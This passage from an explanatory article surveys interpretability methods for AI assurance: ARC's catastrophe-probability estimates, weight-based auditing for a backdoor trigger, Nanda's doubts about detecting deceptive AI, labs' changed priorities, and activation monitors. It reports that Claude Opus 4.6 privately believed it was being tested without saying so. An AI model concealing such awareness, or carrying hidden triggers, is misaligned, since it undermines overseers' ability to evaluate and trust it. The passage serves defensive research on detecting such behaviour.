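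The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hopes to avoid some of these difficulties by estimating how often a model would behave catastrophically instead of proving that it never would. According to Winer, the estimate would come from the model's weights and a description of the inputs, without any examples of the behaviour. The guiding rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, ARC's methods may not infer that two neurons are correlated in general because they are correlated on 100 samples, whereas TWERA relies on this kind of inference.

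ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of an MLP on random inputs more efficiently than sampling does, but its accuracy holds on average over MLPs with random weights. A trained language model has learned structure, and its inputs are far from random noise. Winer lists both among the problems ARC still needs to solve. An estimate would also leave some chance of being wrong, though showing that this chance is less than one in a billion, without relying on sampling, would be a great improvement on what anyone can say today.

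### Where the weights can still help

An auditor can use a map of the weights even if it doesn't support a guarantee about all inputs. Ranking a feature's raw weights gives a list of connections to test, including some that no dataset would have suggested.

In the backdoor example, an auditor might be worried about one feature, $H$. $H$ has at most 10 million possible sources, and chance alone would give about 300 of them a weight more than four standard deviations above zero. If the backdoor weight is also that large, $S$ is on a list of several hundred features. The auditor could try to build prompts that activate each one and see whether $H$ fires. Cleaning up the list with TWERA, as Ameisen and colleagues do, would discard $S$, so the uncorrected ranking is better for this purpose.

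There is some evidence that the prompt-building step can work. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found inputs that activate some SAE features previously listed as never active. A search like this could find a backdoor, but failing to find one would be very weak evidence that none exists.

Weight-based analysis could also help researchers choose test prompts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the inputs to the refusal features include features for many specific kinds of harm. A researcher could look for kinds of harm with no strong connection to the refusal features and test those first. The model might still refuse these prompts, since the information could reach the refusal features through attention or through a feature with a misleading label, but its responses would soon show whether it does.

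In both cases, researchers use the weights to choose an experiment and the model's behaviour as the evidence. Interference then leads to some wasted tests but doesn't undermine the conclusion.

### How researchers now see the prospects

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues against relying on interpretability for assurance. Nanda doesn't expect any current research approach to provide highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, partly because it is hard to prove a negative. Researchers can find evidence for a deception circuit, but if they find none, Nanda asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?"

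The rare trigger is an example of this problem. Nanda still thinks interpretability should be one layer of defence among several. Methods that use only a model's outputs also have serious weaknesses, and a second method helps if it fails in different situations from the first.

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had also turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly.

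Anthropic's team, which produced much of the work on global weights, announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly focused on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to the merits of circuit analysis. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less, and models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating now.

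The change in priorities is therefore only weak evidence that global analysis can't work, but it does show that the people who know the method best don't expect it to provide assurance soon.

Much of the new work translates a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one language model to put an activation into words and another to reconstruct the activation from those words. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Lindsey also sees a more urgent need for monitors that inspect activations directly. Such a monitor works while the model is running, so it can examine a rare trigger when it appears but can't rule one out beforehand.
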